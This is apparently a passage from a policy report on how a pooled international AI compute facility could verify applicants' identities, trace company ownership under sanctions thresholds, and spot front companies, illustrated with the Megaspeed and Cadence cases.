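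The privacy objections are harder to answer. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that automatic reports to Commerce would break the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for providers' customer records. It accepted that collecting the records was legal, but thought that keeping them for two years on every foreign customer would be disproportionate to the risk, conflict with European data-protection law and attract hackers. It also worried about the effect on journalists and dissidents.

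An international facility might not be subject to that American statute, but the danger to dissidents could be worse because the government they fear may have a seat on the board. CDT suggested destroying proof of American status promptly after checking it. A facility could do the same with all applicants' passport scans and keep only the result, the date, the method and a coded identifier for spotting duplicates. It should also bar member governments from browsing applicants' files. Allison and Triolo propose that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information on agreed terms. This would protect trade secrets from foreign states but wouldn't protect researchers from their own governments.

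### Researchers and universities

Universities already check the identities of most of the people a pooled facility would serve. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, uses these checks. An administrator creates a project and invites its leader. The leader logs in through MyAccessID, a European service that sends the person to their own university's login page and passes the result back. The leader can then invite researchers, who log in the same way but can't invite anyone else.

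Registration requires an invitation as well as a login, so someone with a genuine university account but no invitation can get through MyAccessID without being able to register. Approved users receive short-lived certificates and have to log in again to get new ones. Once a university closes the account of someone who has left, that person can no longer log in, so Isambard's staff don't have to find out about the departure themselves.

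Through MyAccessID, a pooled facility could draw on eduGAIN, which links more than 80 national federations and over 8,000 organisations that issue or accept logins. However, Alam and colleagues say that eduGAIN lacks good controls on how strictly its members verify people. A login shows that a university issued an account, but it may not show whether anybody checked the holder's passport, or whether the holder is a professor or a visitor who came for a week's workshop. The facility should ask each university for both facts and treat a missing answer as a weak check.

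People outside the network log in through what Isambard's designers call an "Identity Provider of Last Resort", a separate service that the Isambard team manages on a public cloud for companies, suppliers and government bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute needed it. These accounts don't close automatically when somebody changes jobs, so a facility that copied the arrangement would have to check with employers regularly or set early expiry dates. Because the roughly 20 administrators could do the most damage, they also need a physical security key and at least one human check of their identity.

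The team built all this in less than six months, and 45 trainees used it at once during a workshop. That is good evidence that shared logins are practical for a new AI supercomputer, but it isn't evidence of how well they resist impostors.

When the university itself is the applicant, staff also need to confirm that it exists and that the signatory is authorized to sign for it. They can look it up on the education ministry's list and contact the research office using details they found themselves, because a forger may have supplied the phone number on the application form.

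### Firms

If the applicant is a firm, staff should get the company record directly from the official register, because a scan from the applicant is easy to alter. They then have to check that the person applying represents the company. Knowing a director's name is not enough, because it may be public. Useful evidence includes the director's own identity document, a call to a number found independently, and a payment from an account in the company's name.

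The 14-month-old firm that wants 400,000 hours could pass all of this in a day. Registration shows that a company exists, but not that it is the one the facility thinks it is dealing with. Miller Chevalier describes a case in which American officials alleged that Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, had reason to know that its customer "Central South CAD Center" was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed party. Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

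Cadence's lawyers found the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another entity associated with that customer. If staff record a suspicion only against a name, a related applicant with a different name will not be flagged. Staff should also record the addresses, telephone numbers, payment accounts and people involved, and compare every new application with that record.

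### When somebody has to appear in person

One question in the proposal was whether to refer providers to the digital identity guidelines of NIST, the American standards agency. The guidelines define three levels of identity assurance. At level 1, the checker confirms basic details and has some reason to link them to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a firmer link, such as a match between the applicant's live face and a passport photograph. Applicants can complete this level remotely. At level 3, a trained agent deals with the applicant in person or through equipment that the checking service controls, and records a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint.

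The guidelines grade the security of later logins separately. A thorough passport check achieves little if a stranger can guess the account's password.

Here is one way to apply the levels to the three tiers of request:

| | What staff verify remotely | Who appears in person |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | University login; passport and live face check in tier 2, or in tier 1 if there is no university login | Leaders of tier 3 projects, and tier 2 applicants with no institution |
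| University | Entry on the ministry's list; signatory confirmed through the research office | Nobody, unless the ministry can't confirm the institution |
| Firm | Register entry; signatory's passport and live face check; call to an independently found number | The signatory and the technical lead in tier 3 |

Remote checks work best when staff can confirm that a document came from its stated issuer. Many passports contain a chip that a phone can read, holding data that the issuing state has digitally signed. A photograph of a paper identity card gives staff much less to check. For applicants who have only a paper card, an in-person appointment may be fairer, as long as they can go to a nearby consulate or partner university. Requiring them to fly to the facility would exclude many of the people it is meant to serve.

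Requiring applicants to appear in person stops them from using a fake video, but it doesn't catch a real person with real papers who has agreed to stand in for someone else.

### What the checker sees when it goes wrong

Someone using another person's university account is difficult to spot because the login is genuine, with the right name and institution. A student may have sold the account, or a thief may have tricked a professor into revealing the password. Clues include a new phone registered for security codes the day before, a connection from a country the professor has never mentioned, and a proposal far from their published work. Calling the professor through the department's switchboard usually settles whether they applied. No initial check can prevent an account holder from sharing access after approval.

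Forged identity documents have become cheap. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake was selling realistic images of them for $15, and that its reporter had used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. A single forged image may look perfect, so staff are more likely to spot forgeries by comparing files for repeated details, such as the same tablecloth behind five driving licences from different cities.

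An applicant can try to fool the live check with software that replaces the camera feed with a generated face, which matches the document and turns its head on request. Staff may be fooled even if they watch closely, so it helps to capture the video through an app that detects substituted footage. NIST added protections against forged and injected media to its guidelines in 2025. For a large request, an in-person appointment is safer than a video check.

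AI companies have encountered false identities on a large scale. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for one keen user. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these exchanges with ordinary requests.

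Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. A pooled facility would most want to help these same groups, and would probably offer them the easiest terms.

In August 2025, the company had described a longer-term fraud in which North Korean workers used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and then do the work in remote jobs at large American companies. Someone posing as a researcher could prepare for an interview in the same way, so a fluent conversation about the project is poor evidence of identity.

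In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Someone must present a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limits duplicates but does not prevent them, because 25 willing people could verify 100 organisations in a year. A pooled facility could allow each person to verify only one active application, with exceptions for people who lead two projects.

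These figures include only the accounts the companies caught, so a facility can't use them to work out what share of false applicants its own checks would miss.

### Handling a failed check

Most failed checks will probably have innocent causes. A married name may not match a diploma, a refugee may have no valid passport, and a face check may fail because of poor lighting. Staff should tell the applicant which detail they couldn't confirm and offer another way to prove it, such as a different document, a call with a person, or an appointment. Thirty days would be a reasonable time limit for this. If staff still can't confirm the applicant's identity, the facility should close the application without marking the applicant as a fraud, so that they can try again with better documents.

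If an applicant's document is forged, staff should refuse the application, search for other applications with the same photograph, telephone number or payment account, and suspend any matches until a second reviewer has checked them. They should not automatically tell the applicant's government, because some people use false papers to hide from it. If the forger used a real person's identity, staff should also warn that person and remove their name from the file. Otherwise, a researcher whose passport details were stolen may apply later and find that the facility has already refused them.

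## Tracing who owns and controls a firm

The 14-month-old firm that wants 400,000 GPU-hours could pass every identity check and still be owned in large part by someone the facility would refuse. Suppose the founder holds 40% of its shares, a holding company (H) holds 35% and an investment fund (F) holds 25%. None of these shareholders is a listed party, but one listed party owns 60% of H and half of F. The firm has no majority shareholder, so staff who looked only for an ultimate parent might conclude that it had none.

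### From the applicant to its human owners

Staff begin with the firm's entry in the official company register and the firm's own register of shareholders, which records who holds how many shares of each type. The two should match, and the stakes should add up to 100%. Where the official register doesn't name shareholders, as in Delaware, staff would have to rely on the firm's own records and ask a lawyer or notary to certify them.

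The founder is a person, so that branch ends with an identity check. For H and F, staff request the same documents from the countries where they are registered, and repeat this for every corporate owner they find. Most branches end with people. Some end with a government, which raises separate questions about state ties, or with a publicly traded company that has too many small shareholders to name them all.

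Staff need a chart to keep track of this. A circular from the Cyprus Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) lists what the chart should show, including the name and registration number of every entity in the structure, any nominees, the size of each stake, and whether control comes from capital, votes or something else. Staff should record votes separately from shares because the two can differ greatly. If each of H's shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, H would cast 84% of the votes with 35% of the shares.

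A nominee is a person or company that holds shares in its own name for somebody else. Banks and lawyers often do this for ordinary reasons. The agreement between the nominee and the real owner shows who receives the profits and who decides how the shares are voted. Staff should ask for that agreement and continue up the ownership chart from the real owner.

Trusts are harder to show in a chart of ownership percentages. A settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries, and sometimes a protector can veto the trustee's decisions or replace the trustee. The trustee legally owns the shares but shouldn't profit from them, and the beneficiaries who do profit may have no say in how the shares are managed. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, therefore wants countries to have information on all of these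 people. i-AML's summary of the FATF guidance also lists anyone else with ultimate effective control over the trust. Staff would need to read the trust deed, because the company register may name only the trustee.

### Control without a majority of the shares

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence, whether or not anyone has exercised it. Assessors look for evidence of control in a company's articles of association, shareholders' agreements and minutes of meetings.

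Voting rules can give a minority shareholder a veto. If the example firm's articles require a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, the founder and F have only 65% of the votes between them and can't pass one without H. The listed party owns most of H and can presumably direct its vote, so it can block the budget through H alone. Under the EuroHPC guidance, power over the budget or over the appointment of senior managers can amount to control by itself. For other strategic decisions, such as large investments or technology licences, assessors consider a shareholder's powers together.

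A shareholders' agreement may also let a minority owner choose more than half of the board. In a company with thousands of shareholders, someone with 30% of the shares may win every vote because few of the others turn up. Attendance lists from past meetings can show whether this happens.

F is a fund, and investors in a fund often don't control how it votes. A general partner usually manages the fund and makes those decisions. If the general partner is independent, the listed party's half of F may give it little more than a claim on the profits. But if the listed party were the general partner, it could direct all of F's votes with only 1% of the money. Staff can't tell from the percentages which case applies, so they have to read the partnership agreement.

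Debt is relevant to control if it lets a lender demand concessions on strategy. When a shareholder also lends to the firm, EuroHPC compares the financing with the value of its shares. For example, if H had paid €350,000 for its 35% stake and lent the firm €5 million, repayable on demand, it could probably get most of what it wanted without a vote.

A large customer or supplier can have similar power over a firm, but assessors look for a very long relationship that gives the customer or supplier about as much control over management as ownership would. A 15-year agreement that let one buyer choose which models the firm developed might count, but an ordinary cloud contract wouldn't.

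These questions require judgement, and an applicant can't always predict the answers. Numerical thresholds are easier to apply, though they can miss a controlling lender who owns no shares.

### What the thresholds are for

Anti-money-laundering rules use a 25% ownership threshold to decide whose identity to check, and the bank usually opens the account once it knows who those owners are. Sanctions rules use a 50% threshold to decide when a restriction on an owner also applies to a company. It makes sense for the sanctions threshold to be higher, since a restriction is much more serious than an identity check.

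The 25% threshold varies slightly from place to place. According to KG Legal, new EU rules will change it from "above 25%" to "at least 25%", which would include F's stake of exactly 25%. The 2024 American cloud proposal also used at least 25%. Britain generally uses more than 25%, according to First AML's *Beneficial Ownership / UBOs under AMLR, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 vs UK MLR2017*. The EU may also lower its threshold to 15% for sectors with a high risk of money laundering.

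The new EU rules come from a 2024 regulation known as the "single rulebook" and apply from 10 July 2027. Banks and other regulated firms must look separately for anyone who controls a company by means other than ownership, even if they have already found somebody who owns 25% of it. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains the regulation article by article.

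The best-known 50% rule comes from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Americans must generally treat a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. The Commerce Department copied this approach for export controls in its 2025 Affiliates Rule, which is currently suspended. Neither rule covers a company that listed parties control but own less than half of.

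Private AI companies have also adopted ownership tests. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies from using its products if their ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic doesn't offer those products, such as China. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places, wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic was concerned that such firms could have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services.

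The announcement's ownership threshold is "more than 50%", so a joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a French company would fall just outside it, though the broader wording about control might still cover the venture. The announcement doesn't explain how to calculate an indirect stake, and the method can determine whether a firm is covered.

### Three answers from the same shares

One way to measure the listed party's interest in the example firm is to multiply the percentages along each chain:

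- Through H: 60% × 35% = 21%
- Through F: 50% × 25% = 12.5%
- Together: 33.5%

Staff find the listed party only if they add its stakes across all paths, because each path on its own falls below a 25% threshold. The EU regulation requires this addition, and JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* illustrates it with a person who holds 15% stakes through separate chains.

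OFAC uses a different calculation. At each level, it checks whether sanctioned parties own at least half of the company and, if they do, counts that company's entire stake in the next one. H and F both meet this test, so their stakes of 35% and 25% count in full, and the 60% total bars the firm. Kharon, which sells ownership data, describes the arithmetic as resetting at each level.

| Method | Result for the example firm | What follows |
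|---|---|---|
| 25% test on each path | 21% and 12.5% | Staff miss the listed party |
| 25% test on the total | 33.5% | Staff identify the person behind the stake |
| Treasury's 50% test | 60% | The firm is barred |
| Affiliates Rule's 50% test | 60% | A supplier would need a licence, once the suspension ends |

The 33.5% is roughly the listed party's share of the firm's value, while the 60% is the share of votes held by companies of which that party owns at least half. The 60% is usually more relevant to vetting, because the facility needs to know who can direct the firm. It can still be misleading if an independent manager votes F's shares.

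The Treasury method is also very sensitive to small changes. If the listed party reduced its stake in F from 50% to 49%, F would drop out of the calculation and the total would fall from 60% to 35%. The result from multiplication would barely change, to 33.25%. A facility that used the Treasury method should therefore ask about any stake just below half, especially if the owner sold some shares shortly before the application.

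Multiplication also has a weakness, because the result can shrink as the chain gets longer. In 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which method was correct under the older EU directive. Its example was a chain with stakes of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to exactly 25%, so nobody meets a "more than 25%" test. The authority still lists the question as under review. The owner in that example would meet the new threshold of "25% or more", but would fall below it, at 24.5%, if one of the 50% stakes were 49%.

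The new regulation covers such cases separately. Under the text in Springflod's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024), someone who controls a company that directly holds an ownership interest in the applicant counts as a beneficial owner. The listed party has a majority of H, and H has 35% of the firm, so the listed party counts as a beneficial owner without considering F or multiplying any shares. German practice gives the same result. According to Deloitte Legal, it doesn't permit multiplying the shares and instead requires more than 50% at each level of the structure.

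The EU search continues until it reaches a human being. If the listed party is a company, the beneficial owner is whoever owns or controls it, and that person may not be on any list. Staff should screen every name on the chart, because if they screened only the beneficial owner's name, they could get a clean result for a firm that a listed company partly owns.

### The Affiliates Rule and unknown stakes

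Before the Affiliates Rule, Entity List restrictions applied to a listed organisation and to parts of it that weren't legally distinct, such as a branch. They did not apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary unless it was also listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) said this encouraged listed organisations to create new companies and forced officials to keep adding those companies to the list.

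The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, and it also covered two other American lists. In the rule's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own half of C, so C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, even though multiplying the stakes gives the listed companies a combined interest in D of only 25%.

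Suppliers who knew that a company had a listed owner also had to find out what percentage it owned. If they couldn't, they needed a licence or an exception before going ahead, and a licence application had to explain what they had done to find out. Suppliers could be liable even if they didn't know that a customer was restricted. A large minority stake or shared board members called for further checks but didn't automatically require a licence.

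The Bureau expected the Entity List change to add only about 170 licence applications a year. The change would create more work than that, because suppliers would have to investigate far more customers than would need a licence.

The rule lasted six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal, while China suspended new export controls on rare earths (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The rule was due to return a year later, but days before the deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China.

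In the meantime, the older standard applies, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. The example firm is barred today if the listed party is on the Treasury's main sanctions list. If the party is only on the Entity List, 60% ownership does not by itself restrict the firm, though supplying a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed parent would probably still be illegal.

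A pooled facility could adopt the arithmetic, but it would need to protect the rule from this kind of bargaining. If two powerful members could suspend the ownership test between themselves, the other members would have little reason to trust it. Requiring a vote of the whole board for any suspension would help.

The facility could also reduce the work required to resolve unknown stakes by calculating the best and worst cases. Suppose staff have complete records for H, but F will name only half of its investors. The total is 60% if the listed party owns the unnamed half of F, and 35% if it owns none of F. The result of the 50% test therefore depends on who owns F. Staff could ask F's auditor to certify whether listed parties own at least half of it, without demanding every investor's name. If F refused, staff could hold the application or assume the worst case.

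### How reliable ownership registers are

In principle, staff could look up a company's beneficial owners in a government register. FATF's Recommendation 24, covered on its *Beneficial Ownership* page, asks countries to ensure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really owns companies. It doesn't strictly require a central register. According to Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, countries may use an "alternative mechanism" if it gives efficient access. Open Ownership, which campaigns for registers, doubts that the alternatives are adequate.

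Countries have mostly found it easier to pass beneficial ownership laws than to make them work. FST Media reports that in FATF's fourth round of country evaluations, which began in 2013, 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws and structures in this area, but fewer than one in ten were substantially effective. These figures predate some recent reforms, and they are ratings of whole countries, not measures of how many register entries are wrong. They still give a facility good reason not to treat a register entry as proof.

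In September 2025, FATF's president called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025). In its new round of evaluations, FATF will examine how well national registers work.

Ownership registers have become harder to access in parts of Europe. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the public, because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost at once. Newer EU rules give access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. The treaty for a pooled facility should give vetting staff an explicit right of access, so that they don't have to justify their access in each country.

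Even well-resourced countries can have trouble keeping a beneficial ownership register available. ACAMS's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* reports that Italy's register has been offline since October 2024 because of a case before the EU court. FATF rated Italy "substantial" on eight measures of effectiveness but only "moderate" on corporate transparency.

In March 2025, the United States stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Financial Watchdog Targets Shell Firms as Money Laundering “Getaway Cars”* (2025). The requirement came from the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2024 and earned the country a "largely compliant" rating on Recommendation 24, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *USA scores technical compliance upgrade on beneficial ownership in latest FATF report*.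 Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report. Staff may now find no government record of who owns a start-up formed in Delaware.

Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity with Companies House, the official register, and existing directors had to do so over the following year. The requirement also covers people with significant control, mainly those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Identity verification makes it harder to register an invented director, but it doesn't prove that a verified director makes the company's decisions or that the declared shareholdings are correct.

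A pooled facility has an advantage over these registers because it can withhold computing time until the applicant's documents arrive. A registrar may have to chase a company for months over a missing form.

### Ownership declarations for AI facilities

The EU already uses this advantage with the groups bidding to build and run its gigafactories. A lead company must coordinate each bid, and EU governments, companies or citizens must effectively control that company. Foreign investors can take part, but MLex's *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* reports that European investors must hold the majority and that the projects must exclude high-risk vendors.

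The lead company submits an ownership-control declaration with its bid. In it, the company names everyone who has at least 5% of its capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and describes any special rights attached to their shares. The company also explains how its governing bodies make decisions and lists any lenders, customers or suppliers whose position could give them control. Assessors can ask for documents on every layer of ownership, up to the ultimate owners.

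In an example from the guidance, EU companies and an EU citizen directly hold 80% of a company's shares. Further up the ownership chain, non-EU owners control two of the shareholders, which hold 20% and 40% of the company. Assessors count both stakes in full and conclude that non-EU owners control 60% of the shares. This calculation is close to the Treasury's, except that it depends on control of each intermediate company rather than ownership of half of it.

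Two features of the procedure save a lot of work. Assessors normally skip the detailed check if a bidder says it is under foreign control, since a bidder has no obvious reason to lie about that. Other bidders upload their supporting documents only after their bid has passed the technical evaluation. A pooled facility could also judge the project first, so that it doesn't spend days tracing the owners of a firm whose proposal would fail.

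If a bidder or its shareholders refuse to provide documents, assessors can leave the assessment unfinished, which makes the bidder ineligible. They don't accept business confidentiality as a reason to refuse. A completed assessment is normally valid for 36 months, but the company must report changes immediately.

Some of these rules would be too harsh for ordinary applicants to a pooled facility. For example, when no shareholder has stable control, the EU treats a bidder as foreign-controlled if its ownership shows significant foreign influence. The example firm could lack a stable controller if decisions need only a simple majority and F has an independent manager, because any two of the three shareholders could outvote the third. Because a refusal does so much harm under a compute cap, staff should investigate this kind of doubt before they count it against an applicant.

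For tier 3, a facility could ask for the name of every owner with at least 5%, screen them all and use the Treasury method for automatic refusals. Two reviewers would decide cases in which listed parties fall short of 50%, or in which someone controls the firm without owning shares. For smaller requests, a 25% threshold would spare most young companies from collecting documents from every early investor. The threshold should apply to each owner's total across all paths, because otherwise it would miss the listed party behind H and F.

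The example firm would fail the tier 3 test at 60%. Its founder may not have known who was behind the two investors, and could buy F's shares to reduce the total to 35% and end the automatic refusal. But the listed party could still veto the budget through H, so the reviewers should also ask the firm to remove the two-thirds requirement.

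## Recognising front companies and hidden resale

Suppose the founder of the 14-month-old firm simplifies its ownership. The founder buys the fund's shares, and the holding company sells its stake to a retired engineer with no known affiliations. The ownership chart now ends in two people, neither of them a listed party. The firm could still be a front company if the engineer bought the shares with a listed party's money and takes instructions from that party.

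A front company's papers are often genuine, including its register entry, its director's passport and its shareholder's signature for the shares. Company registers don't record who provides the money, who gives the instructions or who receives the results, so the facility's staff have to work these out from the firm's circumstances.

### Signs worth a question

| What staff notice | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
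|---|---|---|
| The company is only months old | It has no accounts to check its story against | Every start-up is new at some point |
| It has no customers, products or earlier projects | Nothing shows that it needs the computing for itself | Research companies can work for years before they sell anything |
| An unrelated company pays the bill | The payer may be the real user | An investor or grant-giver may pay suppliers directly |
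| Its address, telephone number or director appears in other files | One person may control several applicants | Company-formation agents give thousands of clients the same address |
| Five employees request enough for a large laboratory | Somebody else may be doing the work | A small, skilled team can run a large training job |

The example firm shows the first two signs simply because it is new. New companies also tend to have few staff and to use a formation agent's address, so all four warning signs may only reflect the firm's age. Payment by an outsider is more informative, because being new doesn't explain it.

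The US Commerce Department publishes warning signs of this kind for exporters and calls them red flags. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 that apply to AI chips. Several would work just as well for rented computing:

- The customer gives a home address but orders far more than one person could use.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
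- Its address belongs to a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
- Its address matches or resembles that of a listed party.
- It won't say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Red flags about delivery addresses and freight forwarders matter less when the chips never leave the facility. BIS also tells sellers to ask whether a data centre has enough power and cooling to run the chips it is buying. For rented compute time, staff could ask whether the applicant has the data and engineers to use it.

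Another warning sign is that a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the American controls began. A company founded just after a ban may exist to get around it. But ChatGPT was released the following month and led many honest companies to start buying AI chips. A pooled facility would have the same difficulty with companies founded after the cap took effect, since some would be fronts and others ordinary start-ups that could no longer buy their own hardware. The founding date is a reason to look at the rest of the file, but it shouldn't count for much by itself.

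### The duty to inquire

Under American guidance, a red flag creates a duty to inquire, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It does not by itself forbid a sale. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to investigate and resolve a flag before they go ahead. BIS says that a customer's refusal to confirm something in writing may also be a red flag.

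A question is most useful when someone other than the applicant can confirm the answer. Suppose an unrelated company offers to pay the example firm's $2 million bill, and the founder says the company is an early investor. Staff could ask for the investment agreement, find the investor's contact details independently and call to confirm. If the payer is actually a customer who will receive the finished model, staff should vet that customer as the end user.

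Exporters have a reason not to ask questions, since the answers may lose them a sale. Reviewers at a pooled facility would instead be tempted to refuse an odd-looking applicant without asking, because refusing is quicker than writing to it. The facility should therefore require an inquiry before either a refusal or an approval. The reviewer would record what looked wrong, what the applicant said about it and what evidence settled the matter.

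Avellar and Grunewald propose "enhanced" know-your-customer checks for high-risk cases. The exporter would collect the customer's ownership structure, the names of its executives and major shareholders, its intended end use and the location of its computers. Software would search corporate filings for links to listed parties. The exporter would then sign a form stating that it had resolved and documented any red flags.

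They rate these checks "Medium" for effectiveness, meaning they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could still evade them. The researchers based the ratings on their judgement rather than on tests. The main weakness is the data, since software can't find a link that is missing from its database or out of date. This would be a particular problem with young firms, which have few filings to search. For the example firm, a telephone call to the new shareholder might reveal more than the software.

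### Relying on somebody else's check

A young company has usually been checked already by the formation agent that set it up for a fee. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, the agent should have identified the company's real owner. The facility would save time if it could rely on that check.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how well these agents do the job in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. They assigned customer profiles at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the profile and not the choice of agent.

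Some of the invented customers came from low-risk countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others suggested a risk of corruption, because they came from countries known for it and worked in government procurement. Others suggested terrorist financing, because they came from countries associated with terrorism and worked for charities in Saudi Arabia. In other versions, the customer mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

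Agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Agents in tax havens complied more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

These percentages cover only the agents who replied, and some who did not reply may have been refusing. An agent who asked for nothing in an email might have asked later. The experiment is more than a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. It is still good evidence that a legal duty to check customers does not ensure that anyone checks them.

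Applicants choose their own agents, and those with something to hide have a reason to choose a lax one. The share of front companies with a poorly checked owner is therefore probably higher than the experiment's average. Staff should ask for the documents the agent collected and verify those, instead of accepting the agent's certificate.

If the facility does rely on outside checks, it should test them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors review whether exporters carried out their customer checks, and they rate such audits "Medium" too. The facility could audit agents in the same way, or send them test applications as the three researchers did.

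### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is a useful case because many of its oddities were visible early. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the data-centre company began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese video-game business with state-backed investors. Megaspeed soon spent $2 billion on Nvidia chips, most of which came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military.

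Megaspeed is alleged to have helped Chinese companies get chips, or the use of chips, that American rules kept from them, but nobody has proved this in court. As of 11 November 2026, neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia faced any reported charges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place.

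A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments gives the official timeline (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that, since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations over server purchases.

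Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that claims of diversion to China were investigated and debunked in 2025. The American statement confirms the June inspection but does not include the result, and the criminal case continued afterwards. A clean inspection would be reassuring but not conclusive, because companies can stage what inspectors see.

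Anyone with access to company records and the trade press could have seen that Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had come out of a gaming business and was spending billions on data-centre chips. It would also have matched BIS's red flag for customers with no advanced chips before October 2022, but BIS didn't publish that flag until May 2025.

Visiting the premises revealed more. In 2025, New York Times reporters found two employees at the Singapore office on a weekday (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). For *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) went to the address of an investment firm belonging to the Singaporean behind the company and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the firm. These visits took place after the large purchases, but a supplier could have made similar visits beforehand.

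According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. This is a more serious problem, with fewer innocent explanations. Some chips might have been waiting in a warehouse or running at an undisclosed site, but officials could ask where they were and go and count them.

The other signs are weaker evidence than they may seem now that Megaspeed is on a blacklist. A data-centre firm doesn't need many people in its head office, and many new companies bought chips quickly in 2023. The visible facts justified asking detailed questions before the first large sale, but not calling the company a front.

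A pooled facility could not use chip counts to detect front companies or hidden resale, because its own chips would always be in place. Staff would have to compare what the applicant requests with the applicant's work.

### Renting through an intermediary

A genuine company can also provide computing to a customer who couldn't buy the chips. In December 2025 Barron's reported that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. American rules barred Tencent from buying them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited the arrangement in a letter urging the Senate to regulate remote access. ARI accepted that the arrangement broke no export rule at the time, because Tencent did not own the chips. It also cited a Financial Times report that iFlytek, an AI company under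 American sanctions, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

Checking Datasection's registration and shareholders would not have shown who its customers were, which was the important question. Even if each Blackwell chip scored no higher than an H100, the arrangement would total about 238 million TPP, or 20 times the threshold in the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

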